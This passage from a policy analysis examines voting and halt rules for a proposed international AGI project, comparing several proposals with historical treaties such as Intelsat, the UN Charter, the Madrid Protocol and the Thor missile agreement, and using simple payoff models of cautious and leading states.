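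Bostrom argues that this model suits the interests of the people who would have to agree to it better than a "CERN for AGI" would. Current owners and staff of AI companies would keep more of what they have. Investors would provide the money, whereas a joint project would need huge sums from governments. Companies and property law already exist, while a new international body could take years to set up, might work slowly, and would have to protect its secrets while employing staff from many countries. Foreign elites who owned shares would have a reason to want the company to succeed, and rival governments might feel less need to race. He thinks Forethought's kind of project, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, is closer to his own because its members also expect a financial return.

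These are good reasons for a leading power and for investors, but they don't address D's main concern. Shares pay off when the company does well and might be worthless in a disaster, which is what a halt right insures against. Without a seat, D also has no inspectors and may learn of a warning sign only when the company or the host government chooses to tell it.

Bostrom concedes that a CERN-like project might be fairer and more agreeable to some great powers, and that states might be more willing to give up their own programmes for a joint body than for an American company. He also expects rivals such as China to keep their own projects under his model for now. Some of his case against joint projects therefore depends on how many states need to stop their own training. If all of them must, a company's familiar legal form is a smaller advantage.

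### The proposals side by side

The last two columns below are inferred from the interests of each kind of state, because no government has yet had to accept or refuse any of these rules.

| Proposal | Who can halt training, and how | Default if members disagree | Likely to attract | Likely to put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, by vote | The United States, with its majority | Whatever the United States prefers | The United States | China and very cautious states |
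| Forethought, if each leader can use every switch alone | Any of the nine founders, by shutting down the data centres | Training stops | Cautious founders | The United States, and China, which has no switch |
| Aarne and Petrie, renewal by majority | Two of three approvers, by refusing to sign | Training continues if a majority renews the old rules | Major states that trust at least one other approver | Small states without their own signature |
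| Aarne and Petrie, unanimous renewal | Any approver, by refusing to sign | Chips lock or fall back on limited uses | Cautious approvers | Leading powers |
| Scher and colleagues (a ban, not a joint project) | The United States or China, by refusing approval before a run; the technical body, by a pause order that either can apparently veto | No frontier training; a smaller run that has approval continues | Cautious states | A leading power that values its lead |
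| Goldstein and Salib | Not stated | Not stated; training probably continues | China, and an American government unsure of winning | Third countries |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Not stated; probably the appointed leadership | Not stated; training probably continues | Middle powers that want speed | Very cautious states |
| Bostrom | The host government, by law; with the optional keys, two thirds of the key-holding countries, by staying silent | The company keeps training | The host government and investors | Cautious states that want protection more than profit |

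## Check the rule against organisations that states joined or refused

The last two columns of that table are guesses about what governments would accept. Governments' actual choices about blocking rights over satellites, atomic energy, seabed mining, Antarctica and missiles offer a partial check.

### Intelsat, 1964: a block that ran out after 60 days

Forethought's AI project resembles Intelsat, a satellite consortium. In 1964 the United States was the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites. It founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Australia and Japan to own and run one global system. Comsat, a private company created under an act of Congress, managed the work.

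Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which was based on its expected use of the system. The annex to the founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave the United States 61.0% of the votes, fifteen European states 30.5% between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together 8.5%.

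*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) gives the American share as 60.1%, which looks like 61.0% with two digits swapped. Doyle's contemporary account, *International Satellite Communications and the Law*, also gives 61%. The difference affects whether the United States could have lost its majority, because newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, with every founder giving up the same proportion of its share. That would have reduced 61.0% to 50.6%, still a majority, but 60.1% to 49.9%.

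For ordinary decisions, a majority of the votes cast was enough, so the United States could decide alone once enough other members were present. For fourteen kinds of decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which in practice meant the United States plus 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. On four of the fourteen, the margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within 60 days, and those three countries' votes were then exactly enough.

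| Decision | Votes needed besides the American ones | Could a united Europe block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | None, if there is a quorum | No |
| Satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches for the first global system | 12.5%, then 8.5% after 60 days | For 60 days only |
| Ten other matters, such as charges and standards for ground stations | 12.5% | Yes |

After 60 days, Europe could still block a decision in the second row if Canada, Australia or Japan sided with it. The same coalition could stop ordinary business by staying away, because a quorum also required 8.5% beyond the largest member's share.

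Europe could block a decision only if it stayed united. With Canada, Australia and Japan on its side, the United States needed only one of Britain, France or West Germany to win a vote. Europe's block would also weaken as the organisation grew. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could reach 12.5% without any of the original European members, if everyone else agreed. Europe could therefore have lost its block without any amendment to the treaty, which is another reason to redo the count for the largest membership a treaty allows.

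For the decisions in the second row, disagreement meant that nothing new got built, so Europe's power resembled a halt right with a 60-day limit. But this power applied more to new commitments than to work in progress. The founders had to honour contracts that Comsat had signed before the treaty opened for signature, including the one for the first satellite, which went into orbit in April 1965. A halt right that exempted runs already under way would be of little use to D.

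MacAskill and Hadshar report that members took most decisions unanimously. This could be because the Americans compromised to avoid a 60-day wait, or because the Europeans gave way, knowing they would lose on day 61.

### Why both sides signed

The United States could have built the system alone. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, prepared for talks in February 1964, said European countries were at least several years from launching such satellites on their own rockets. It said American bargaining power might be at its peak, and it sought partners on terms that would not delay Comsat's schedule.

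Building the satellite system alone would have been technically easy for the United States, but it had political reasons to want partners. MacAskill and Hadshar explain that Washington hoped to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union by serving poor countries as well as rich ones, and a system imposed by one country would have spoiled that. The government also wanted to avoid the likely alternative, a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T. And it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

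The Europeans had a worse alternative to joining. They considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that their technology wasn't good enough. By joining, they got access to the inventions, a chance at the manufacturing contracts and a promise that everyone would renegotiate. The State Department had expected that Comsat would get to run the system in the early years only in exchange for that promise.

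The treaty set dates for this promise by requiring a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and obliging the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The conference met in February 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and ended Comsat's management after a transition. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) also gave each state one vote in an assembly that decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. On general policy, the assembly could only give views and recommendations.

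MacAskill and Hadshar think a similar trade might suit an AGI project, with the United States keeping control early and giving some up later. A cautious state should be wary of this trade. Abbott Washburn, an American who took part in the later Intelsat talks, recalls in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat was for six years "very much a creature of the United States". Intelsat's European members could wait nine years for a larger say because a badly chosen satellite would not have put them in danger. But D wants to be able to stop the run that might produce AGI, and if that run comes before the renegotiation, the promise of a larger say later is worth nothing to D.

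Bargaining as a group helped the Europeans. Comsat wanted to deal with each country separately, but the Europeans refused. Chayes reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that the highest levels of government in London and Paris considered the political stake in European unity "enormous". A few months later, the treaty's voting rule let the Europeans block decisions, but only if they voted together. Chayes also reported that Sweden and Austria had flatly refused to join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. A better voting rule would not have met that objection, because it was about the system's purpose. Armed forces eventually set up separate systems, and Sweden signed in September 1964.

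According to Doyle, 19 states had signed by mid-January 1965. Austria had not yet signed, but it appears in the longer list of parties in the UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* (1964). Together, the two lists show that more than 40 states eventually joined, most of them with very few votes.

The Soviet Union didn't join. American officials had invited it several times, but they had also decided not to let it slow the system down. They kept the negotiations out of the UN partly because they feared Soviet delay. Chayes advised waiting until June 1964 to hold talks with Moscow, when the European negotiations would be far enough along that Soviet participation would pose minimal risk. According to the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, Soviet delegates called the plan discriminatory and questioned why telephone traffic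 should give the Americans a majority. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first.

Washington thus avoided strategic halts by choosing its partners, much as Forethought's plan does by leaving China out of the founding group. Washington could do this safely in 1964 because the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, didn't start until 1971 and stayed small. A Chinese AI programme outside a joint project would probably be a much stronger competitor.

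### The great powers' veto, 1945 and 1946

The five great powers made a veto their condition for joining the United Nations. Under Article 27 of the 1945 Charter, Security Council decisions, except on procedure, needed seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. At the San Francisco conference, Australia led an attempt to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, which failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, tore up his copy of the draft to show the other delegates that rejecting the veto would mean tearing up the Charter.

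Smaller states accepted the veto because the alternative was an organisation without the great powers, or none. They also got a weaker power to block resolutions. The five permanent members needed two more votes to pass a resolution, so any five of the six elected members could stop it together. According to Forethought's overview of voting structures, the other states had insisted on this supermajority. The Charter also promised to put a review conference on the agenda after ten years. No such conference has met, and the Charter, unlike the Intelsat treaty, did not require one.

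The Security Council veto is close to the opposite of a halt right, because it mostly blocks new measures, such as sanctions or the use of force. The UN shows that powerful states demand such a veto and that weaker states sometimes join anyway. In the earlier calculation, however, D refused to join when E had a veto over halts. This may be because D would give up more. Weaker states that joined the UN in 1945 kept their armies and alliances, whereas D would hand over money and researchers and stop its own frontier training.

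A veto also doesn't guarantee that a leading power will join. The council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, needed unanimity for most decisions, so the United States would have had a veto. The Senate still refused to approve membership in 1919 and 1920.

In June 1946, a year after the San Francisco conference, Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, where he represented the United States. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. The plan is the closest historical match to a joint AI project in purpose, because states would have developed a dangerous technology together and given up developing it alone. Baruch insisted on removing the veto that would let a state block the punishment of a country that broke the rules.

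The Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in a UN where most members were friendly to the United States. But it had other reasons to refuse. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, foreign inspectors would have entered Soviet territory, and Stalin already had a bomb programme. He would probably have refused even with the veto, so we can't tell from this case how much the voting rule mattered.

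The dispute was about penalties, which a halt right would also need. If the other members can punish E for ignoring a halt, E may ask for a veto over the punishment. If E gets one, D's halt right again depends on E's goodwill. An earlier American draft, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had avoided this problem by leaving out penalties and spreading the atomic plants among countries. If one state seized the plants on its soil, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

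### Seabed mining: blocking chambers and a default in favour of mining

In 1982, states voted 130 to 4 to adopt the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which placed deep seabed mining under an international authority. The United States voted against it. The Reagan administration said the decision-making rules did not protect American interests. It objected that other states could later amend the mining rules and bind the United States without its consent. It also opposed limits on production and the compulsory transfer of technology.

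A 1994 agreement rewrote the mining rules to bring the industrial states in. The authority's council has 36 members, some of whom sit in small chambers, including a chamber of four large consumers of the minerals and another of four major investors. If the council cannot reach consensus, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the council, and a majority of any chamber can block it. Three large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want. The agreement requires only that no chamber has a majority against a decision, so an absent member does not help to block it. Forethought instead describes the rule as requiring a majority of each chamber in favour.

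Once the authority's technical commission recommends a mining project, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of every chamber. If the council does nothing for a set period, normally 60 days, the project is approved by default. This gives mining states almost the reverse of a halt right. Three large consumers can block new general rules, but even a dozen cautious members cannot stop a project that the commission supports.

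Germany and Britain refused to sign in 1982, but Germany joined in 1994 and Britain in 1997. The chambers may have helped, but the same agreement also removed the production limits and the compulsory technology transfer, so we can't tell which change persuaded them.

The United States has not joined the International Seabed Authority. Forethought's note suggests that this is because the authority refused weighted voting. That is doubtful, because the Clinton administration accepted the new terms and signed the 1994 agreement. The Senate has never approved it. An AI treaty might likewise win the president's support and still fail in the Senate, where it would need a two-thirds vote.

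The United States also kept the option of mining the seabed without joining the treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. A state that can go ahead alone may refuse to join a treaty even after others have rewritten it for that state.

### Antarctica, 1991: a ban that one state could have kept for ever

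The Antarctic negotiations came closest to what a leading power would fear from a unilateral halt right, and they include an example of cautious states using a block. In 1988 the states that govern Antarctica agreed on a convention to regulate mining there, but Australia and France then announced that they would not ratify it. The convention could not take effect without the states that claim Antarctic territory, which include Australia and France, so it never came into force. The two states stopped the industry before any company had started mining in Antarctica.

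The governments turned to a ban instead. Under a draft from April 1991, the ban would last at least 50 years, and lifting it after that would require the consent of all the voting states, then 26. Any one of them could have kept it in place forever. The United States objected to this veto and held up the agreement in June.

The final text, the Madrid Protocol of October 1991, kept the ban and added a way out. Article 25 works in steps:

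1. Once the protocol has been in force for 50 years, any voting state can call a conference to review it.
2. The conference can adopt a change by a majority that includes three quarters of the original 26.
3. The change takes effect only if three quarters of the voting states ratify it, including all 26.
4. If it has not taken effect within three years, any state can give notice and leave two years later.

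A single original state can still prevent the ban from being lifted for everyone. But it can't hold the others to the ban permanently, because a state can leave five years after the conference adopts the change. President Bush accepted this in July 1991. The protocol came into force in January 1998, after all 26 states had ratified it, so no state can use the review procedure before 2048 or leave under the clause before about 2053.

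The United States conceded more than it may seem. The clause lets it leave only after a conference has adopted a change with broad support. It agreed to be bound for half a century and objected only to one other state being able to keep it bound forever. This is encouraging for a drafter who hopes to offer an exit clause.

The Antarctic case is only limited encouragement, because mining there was worth very little in 1991 and the minerals would still be there in 2048. A six-month lead in AI can disappear in that time, so a leading power that had to wait five years to leave would have lost the lead it wanted to protect by leaving.

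### Blocks that one member could use alone

From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American-built Thor missiles under a 1958 agreement. A launch took two keys. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Either government could unilaterally block a launch by not turning its key, so neither had to rely on the other's good faith.

Both governments had reasons to want this. American law did not allow the United States to hand over the warheads, and British ministers needed to tell Parliament that nobody could fire missiles from British soil without ministers' agreement. For American bombers in Britain, the two governments had relied since the early 1950s on an understanding that they would decide jointly whether to use the bases, but Britain had no key to enforce it.

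Thor is the best precedent for a halt right that a weaker state controls physically, but it is a poor guide to how much a leading power gives up by granting one. A missile can deter while it stays on its launcher, whereas an AI project loses time and money every day its computers stand idle. The British key also controlled only the missiles in Britain, and the United States had many other nuclear weapons.

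Britain later declined to buy such a key. When American cruise missiles arrived in 1983, the Thatcher government said it could have had a dual key if it had paid for the missiles, but did not think this worth the expense. It relied on the older understanding instead. A government that trusts its ally may place little value on a physical block, as the insurance formula predicts when *p* is close to zero.

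The members of ITER, the international fusion project, include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. Forethought reports that the EU has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, but that the budget, new members, amendments and the choice of director-general all need unanimity. If so, any one member could block these decisions. ITER is the only case here in which the United States and China both accepted a rule that lets one state obstruct a joint technology project.

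They probably accepted it because obstruction would do little harm. No member was close to building a fusion power plant alone, so none would lose a lead if the budget stalled. The United States had already left an earlier phase of the project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, and the others had carried on without it.

### Two statistical studies

Kucik and Reinhardt asked in 2008 whether escape clauses make states more willing to join an agreement. They studied the world trade regime, which lets a member raise tariffs against imports sold at unfairly low prices. A country can use this escape clause only if it has an anti-dumping law and officials to apply it, so they could compare countries that were able to use the clause with those that were not.

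The countries able to use it were significantly more likely to join. They also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. A government already planning to join might pass an anti-dumping law as part of its preparations, in which case the law would not be the cause of its joining. Kucik and Reinhardt corrected for this statistically and still found the effect. Such corrections depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test, but theirs is the only study here that measures the effect of a treaty term on joining.

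The finding supports an escape clause for E more than a halt right for D. An anti-dumping duty lets a country temporarily depart from its own promise and does not stop anyone else's trade. The equivalent in an AI project would be a clause that let E continue training during a halt or leave the project. Either option might make E more likely to join, but would make D's halt right less valuable.

Blake and Payton's 2015 study covers voting rules. They collected data on about 300 organisations that governments founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought gives the distribution for 266 of them:

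| Voting rule | Approximate share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Majority | 45% |
| Unanimity | 35% |
| Weighted votes | 20% |

Smaller organisations and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity, while how democratic the founders were made no significant difference. Forethought describes its note as rough and partly based on conversations with language models, so Blake and Payton are a better source for exact percentages.

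An AI project with ten members would be small and concerned with security, so these results suggest that its founders would lean towards unanimity. These results do not show that unanimity would attract more members. The data contain only organisations that governments created, so they exclude any proposed organisation that failed because a leading power rejected its veto. They also do not show which states declined to join the organisations that did form.

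The categories also do not distinguish organisations where work stops by default from those where it continues, which is the distinction that matters most for a halt right. Both kinds count as unanimity organisations if they need unanimity to act. Many organisations also use different rules for different decisions. Under the seabed agreement, for example, the council has one rule for general policy and nearly the opposite rule for mining projects.

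### What transfers to a joint AI project

These cases were selected because each involves a power to block or leave and at least one state with a strong alternative. They are not a random sample, so a drafter would learn very little from counting how many leading powers joined or refused. States also had other strong motives in every case. The Cold War alone could explain most of the American interest in Intelsat and most of the Soviet hostility to Baruch's plan.

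Few of the cases involved stopping a technology in progress. The Security Council votes on political measures. Australia and France prevented mining that had not started, and the keys to the Thor missiles controlled the use of a finished weapon. Intelsat's 60-day block was the closest case, but its members were arguing about cost and design, and a wrong decision would not have threatened anyone's survival.

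With those reservations, the evidence about leading powers is fairly consistent. Where the United States had something to lose from delay, it let other states block decisions only within a limit, such as Intelsat's 60 days. Over Antarctica, where delay did it little harm, it accepted a limit of 50 years but still wanted a way out. At ITER, where nobody had a lead, it agreed that the budget would need unanimous approval. This fits the earlier estimate, in which a halt harms E more the faster its lead is disappearing. A drafter can reasonably expect an American government to look first at how long a halt could last.

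There is much less evidence that halt rights attract weaker states. Most of the weaker states in these cases joined without any power of their own to block decisions. More than 40 joined Intelsat, and smaller states accepted the Security Council veto. Forethought points out that Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Chinese-led lender, with about 3% and 1% of the votes. This might suggest that D is bluffing when it demands a halt right.

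But those states had little to fear from what they were joining. A minority shareholder in a development bank can lose its money, and a small member of Intelsat could pay too much for telephone service. Australia and France, however, decided that Antarctic mining itself was dangerous, and they blocked a convention that their partners had spent years negotiating. A drafter should therefore ask how much each government fears the technology before assuming it will accept a small vote.

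## Negotiate terms that keep both kinds of state in

If a leading power worries most about how long a halt could last, a drafter can start by offering shorter halts. Other terms can also change who joins, but most that attract one kind of state make the project somewhat less attractive to the other.

### Let one member halt briefly and several halt for longer

Any member of the ten-state project could halt a training run on its own for one week. Training would then resume unless enough members voted to extend the halt.

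An unwarranted halt cost E 12 points in the earlier calculation. If that halt lasted three months and the cost is proportional to time, a week costs E about 1 point. At a threshold of one, the project is then worth

10 − 3 × 0.006 − 1 × 0.401 = 9.6

to E, compared with 5.2 when a lone halt could last three months. This assumes that members extend every warranted halt. If a rival uses its week in every run, the value to E is still 9.0, well above its outside option of 6.5.

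A week may be too short to investigate a warning sign. By the same calculation, E would accept unilateral halts of up to eight weeks if no member is hostile, but only up to about three weeks if a rival always uses its right to halt.

Repeated halts bring back the earlier loss. If a rival halts the run four times, the value to E falls to 6.0 and E stays out. Twelve one-week halts lose as much value as one three-month halt. The treaty therefore has to limit how often members can halt alone. One halt per member per run is not strict enough, since four hostile members could each halt the run once. But a single limit for the whole project would let a rival use up the allowance before D needed it.

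A better rule might bar a member from halting the next run alone if its halt fails the extension vote. A rival that halts whenever it can would then stop only every second run. D raises a false alarm in one run in twenty, so it would lose the right because of false alarms in only about 5% of runs.

D gains much less than E from making halts shorter, because a dangerous run that resumes after a week is still dangerous. If *q* is the chance that a real warning wins the extension vote, the project is worth about

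9.94*q* − 0.07

to D. That exceeds D's outside option of 5 only if *q* is at least 51%, so a real warning needs about an even chance or better of winning the vote.

The chance depends on how many votes an extension needs and on what members learn during the week. The last two columns of the table assume that a third of the members that had missed a real danger recognize it after the tests, and that no additional members come to believe a false alarm.

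| Votes needed to extend | Value to D if nobody learns anything | Value to D if a third are convinced | Value to E if a third are convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 7.7 |

With a threshold of three and no short halts, D gets 8.3 and E gets 9.4. Adding the short halt raises D to 9.7 and leaves E at 9.4, but only if the week produces evidence. If it doesn't, both end up slightly worse off. The treaty should therefore oblige the engineers to hand over the logs and the half-trained model as soon as a member calls a halt.

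### Give the halt right to founding members only

Forethought's proposal gives only the founding members access to its kill switches. Fewer governments can then halt the project over a false alarm, so a leading power can tolerate a lower threshold for a halt.

Suppose halts again last three months, but only some of the ten members can call one, each acting alone. E accepts up to six members with this right, including itself if it has the right. With five, the project is worth 7.1 to E and 8.8 to D, even if D is not one of the five. With seven, the value to E falls to 6.3 and E stays out.

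D does well in this example because the formula assumes that the founders would halt for any danger D cares about. They probably would halt for an accident that threatened everyone, but they would be much less likely to halt a run that might let them dominate the states without a halt right. If half of the danger D fears is this kind of domination, the value to D falls from 8.8 to 4.2, and D refuses to join.

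Forethought proposes other protections for states outside the founding group. The project would promise even non-members in good standing that it won't use AI to violate their sovereignty and that they will get a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". These promises address what those states have reason to fear, but a state couldn't enforce them by halting the project.

A drafter could instead let later members earn a halt vote, for example by having evaluators who can test a half-trained model. This would keep out the passive voters that make halting harder, and it would give D a reason to join before it qualifies. But the founders could set a test that nobody passes, so the treaty should specify the test and have someone other than the founders decide who passes.

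### Ask for an extra vote when rivals disagree

Suppose B is E's rival and votes to halt every run. With an ordinary threshold of two votes, any one other member can then halt a run, and the project is worth only 5.5 to E.

The treaty could name B and E as a pair and require one more vote whenever they disagree about a halt. B would then need the support of two other members. The value to E rises to 8.6, while the value to D stays at about 9.2. If B turns out to be honest, the rule lowers the value to D from 9.4 to 9.0, because some real warnings will fall one vote short.

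The rule treats the two rivals alike, so China and the United States might both tolerate it. China could worry less about an American halt that only one American ally supported. B could get around the rule by having a friendly state vote in its place. Naming more pairs would help prevent this, but a long enough list would amount to a higher threshold for everyone.

### Pay the leading power

Aarne and Petrie suggest that if an equal agreement doesn't attract the leader, the state that is behind could offer concessions. Their model gives a rough idea of how large the concessions would have to be.

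With those values, racing is worth 1.08 to a power with an 80% chance of winning. If that power expects to lose 0.07 to other members' halts, cooperation has to be worth at least 1.15 to it, which is 0.15 more than the original 1. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the weaker power, which has a 20% chance of winning. The weaker power could give up that 0.15, lose another 0.07 to halts, and still be much better off inside the agreement.

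The two powers' chances of winning add up to 1, so racing is worth *W* × (1 − *c*) to them jointly, where *W* is the value of winning and *c* is the chance of catastrophe. Cooperation is worth 2 to them jointly, minus what each loses to halts. There is a payment that satisfies both when

*W* × (1 − *c*) < 2 − 2*d*

where *d* is each state's expected loss from halts. With *c* at 10% and *d* at 0.07, this holds if *W* is below about 2.07. If both governments value winning at more than that, no payment between them is large enough. The calculation also assumes that a concession is worth as much to the state that receives it as it costs the state that makes it, which is doubtful for something like military security.

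Compensating for idle hardware would be cheap. At the hardware costs used earlier, an idle week wastes about $99 million, which the nine other members could cover for $11 million each. A common fund would be better than charging the state that called the halt, because a small, cautious state might not dare to use a right it had to pay for. But the fund would not make up for a lost lead.

The leader's payment should not include extra votes, because those would make halting harder for everyone else. E could take its extra profit as non-voting equity, as companies would under Forethought's plan.

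Members could also contribute chips. Forethought suggests that the chip-producing states could offer the United States priority on orders, guaranteed quantities, more production capacity and a promise not to supply countries in bad standing.

The United States may be able to get some of this without a joint AI project. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine other countries on protecting sensitive technology and strengthening supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, all on Forethought's list of founders, also signed, so each now has less to offer in return for a halt right.

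The Netherlands and Germany were not among the ten signatories. The Dutch government's control over exports of ASML's machines may therefore be the strongest offer the weaker states have left. Before they promise the chips, they should ask for the halt right, because they can't bargain with that promise once they have made it.

### Let members leave, but limit what they can take

A right to leave makes joining less risky for E, because it limits how much E can lose if the others misuse their halt rights. But if E can leave at once and restart the run at home, a halt lasts only as long as E accepts it.

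A notice period can keep E bound for a while. If E must give three months' notice before withdrawing, and any halt in force continues until the notice expires, D should value its halt right as a right to delay E by three months. That delay would be worth a great deal if the danger were a fault that engineers could fix in that time, but little if the danger were E's own plan to use the technology against the other members.

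If E leaves, what it can take with it may matter more than how long it has to wait. Suppose E has a 60% chance of winning alone, which makes racing worth 0.81 to it, and a long halt has reduced the value of membership to 0.7. E would then leave. But if it couldn't take the project's model weights, and its chance of winning were therefore only 45%, racing would be worth 0.61 and E would stay.

Forethought's plan would help, because the project would own the models and the founders would share the encrypted weights. But if the United States left the project, its government would be well placed to seize the half of the computers on American soil.

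D needs its own exit. If E ignores a halt, the treaty could immediately release the other members from their promises to supply chips and to ban their own frontier training. This would restore some of the leverage D gave up by joining and make E more reluctant to ignore a halt, at least until E had all the chips it needed.

### Sign interim terms and promise to renegotiate

States that can't agree on a permanent halt rule may still agree on a temporary one. Forethought's draft treaty is written as an interim arrangement. Permanent terms would follow within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first.

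That timetable suits a leading power much better than a cautious state. For D, it has the same flaw as the Intelsat bargain: the run that D most wants to be able to stop would come before the new terms. D should ask for a conference to be held before the first training run that the engineers expect to produce a system able to automate AI research.

The treaty also has to state what happens if the conference fails. If the old rule continues, members who prefer it can refuse to negotiate. If all training stops, every member gains the power to halt the project by refusing to agree. A milder default would lower the threshold from three votes to two. In the earlier calculation, that raises the value to D from 8.3 to 9.4 and lowers the value to E from 9.4 to 8.8. E would dislike the change enough to negotiate but would still be better off staying.

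Scholefield and colleagues describe a related approach, the framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and settle the details later in separate protocols. They cite the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who advise listing the likely protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, and settling verification immediately. Villalobos and Maas also recommend offering market access and shared benefits to encourage states to take part.

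A framework agreement could bring in a leading power that isn't ready to accept a halt right, but a cautious state should not let the drafters leave the halt rule to a later protocol. The United States ratified the UN climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which added binding emissions targets. A leading power could similarly join an AI framework, refuse the halt protocol, and keep its freedom to train.

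Aarne and Petrie consider another way to reassure states about future terms, a "ratchet" under which rules can only become more permissive. It would protect E from restrictions it hadn't agreed to. But members could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger, so D would need strict ones from the first day. Aarne and Petrie think this might be acceptable after a major incident that convinced everyone the risks were real but left their extent unclear.

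### Decide whom to invite first

In Forethought's plan, campaigning inside the United States first prompts Washington to open talks. A small group of other democracies agrees on a common position in advance and bargains with the United States as a bloc. The members then invite everyone else. Forethought reasons that a small group can agree faster and that the other democracies have more bargaining power together.

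Some possible members of such a group are already working together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Chatham House counts 20 countries and the EU. Finland, a founder of the European laboratory EFAI, helped lead that statement and backed the Paris call on AI safety. In November Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

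Britain did not join the September statement, but Chatham House notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised British leadership on a global AI agreement and that AI will be prominent in Britain's G20 presidency next year.

The group's bargaining power depends on what it can do if Washington refuses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that American allies would rather pay to join a US-led project, but could build their own if the United States excluded them. Putting their resources into their own project would slow an American one compared with China's. That gives Washington a reason to bargain, though it is an awkward threat for countries that rely on the United States for defence. The paper admits that a joint project without the United States would face challenges that undermine its credibility.

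EFAI shows one of those challenges, dependence on American processors. Libnanews reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, and that one of the founding partners is AMD, an American chipmaker. At the project's launch in Paris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe should invest where the "risks of dependency are the greatest", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

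#### Early members choose the threshold

Suppose nine states with D's preferences write the treaty before E arrives. The same formula gives each state 9.16 at a threshold of one and 9.15 at a threshold of two, before subtracting anything for E's absence. The difference is far smaller than the error in any of the inputs, so the founders could easily choose the unilateral right because it sounds safer.

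When the founders invite E, it will join if the halt threshold is two states but not if it is one. If amendments need unanimity, a single founder can block the change that would bring E in, or demand something for agreeing to it.

The group should therefore settle its bargaining position first, but wait to set the threshold until E is in the talks. It also shouldn't start the project without E just to pressure it into joining. If each member loses 6 points when E is absent, as in the earlier example, the nine-state project is worth only 3.2 to each, less than they would get by staying out.

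A European project could face this problem soon. Libnanews reports that the public consortium that will hold shares in EFAI's laboratory is supposed to be open to other states. Later members will have to accept or refuse whatever voting rule the seven founders write.

#### Start with the United States, or with the United States and China

If E writes the rule, it will choose a threshold of three, as long as it wants D to join and knows what D will accept. D then gets 8.3, modestly less than the 9.4 it would get at two, but starting with E removes the risk that E never joins. The greater risk to D is that E also writes the other clauses, including the one on vote shares. Starting with E also requires a willing American government, and there was none in November 2026.

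Scher and colleagues would start their agreement with the United States and China together, and a joint project could do the same. The governing council they propose could later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI. They argue that having few parties makes the agreement more responsive and flexible. Scholefield and colleagues report that the campaign group PauseAI has a similar order of priority, with the United States and China first, followed by the EU.

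The next table compares the starting points. In the last two rows, all ten states are members but only the United States (E) and China can vote to halt. Everyone votes honestly, and halts last three months.

| Who writes the rule | Halt rule | Value to D | Value to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cautious states | Any one of ten members | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Nine cautious states | Any two of ten | 9.4 | 8.8 |
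| The United States | Any three of ten | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| The United States and China | Either of them | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| The United States and China | Both together | 1.6 | 7.5 |

D would join a project in which either superpower could halt training, even if D had no vote. It would refuse if a halt required both superpowers to agree. But mutual suspicion would probably lead the two governments to require joint agreement, since China could otherwise stop every run.

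Starting with both superpowers deals with the problem of a rival outside the project, which the other orders leave for later. If inspectors can verify the ban on outside training, both superpowers might accept each having the right to halt the project alone for a short time. D should try to get a vote on extending a halt before the superpowers sign, because they would have little reason to grant one afterwards.

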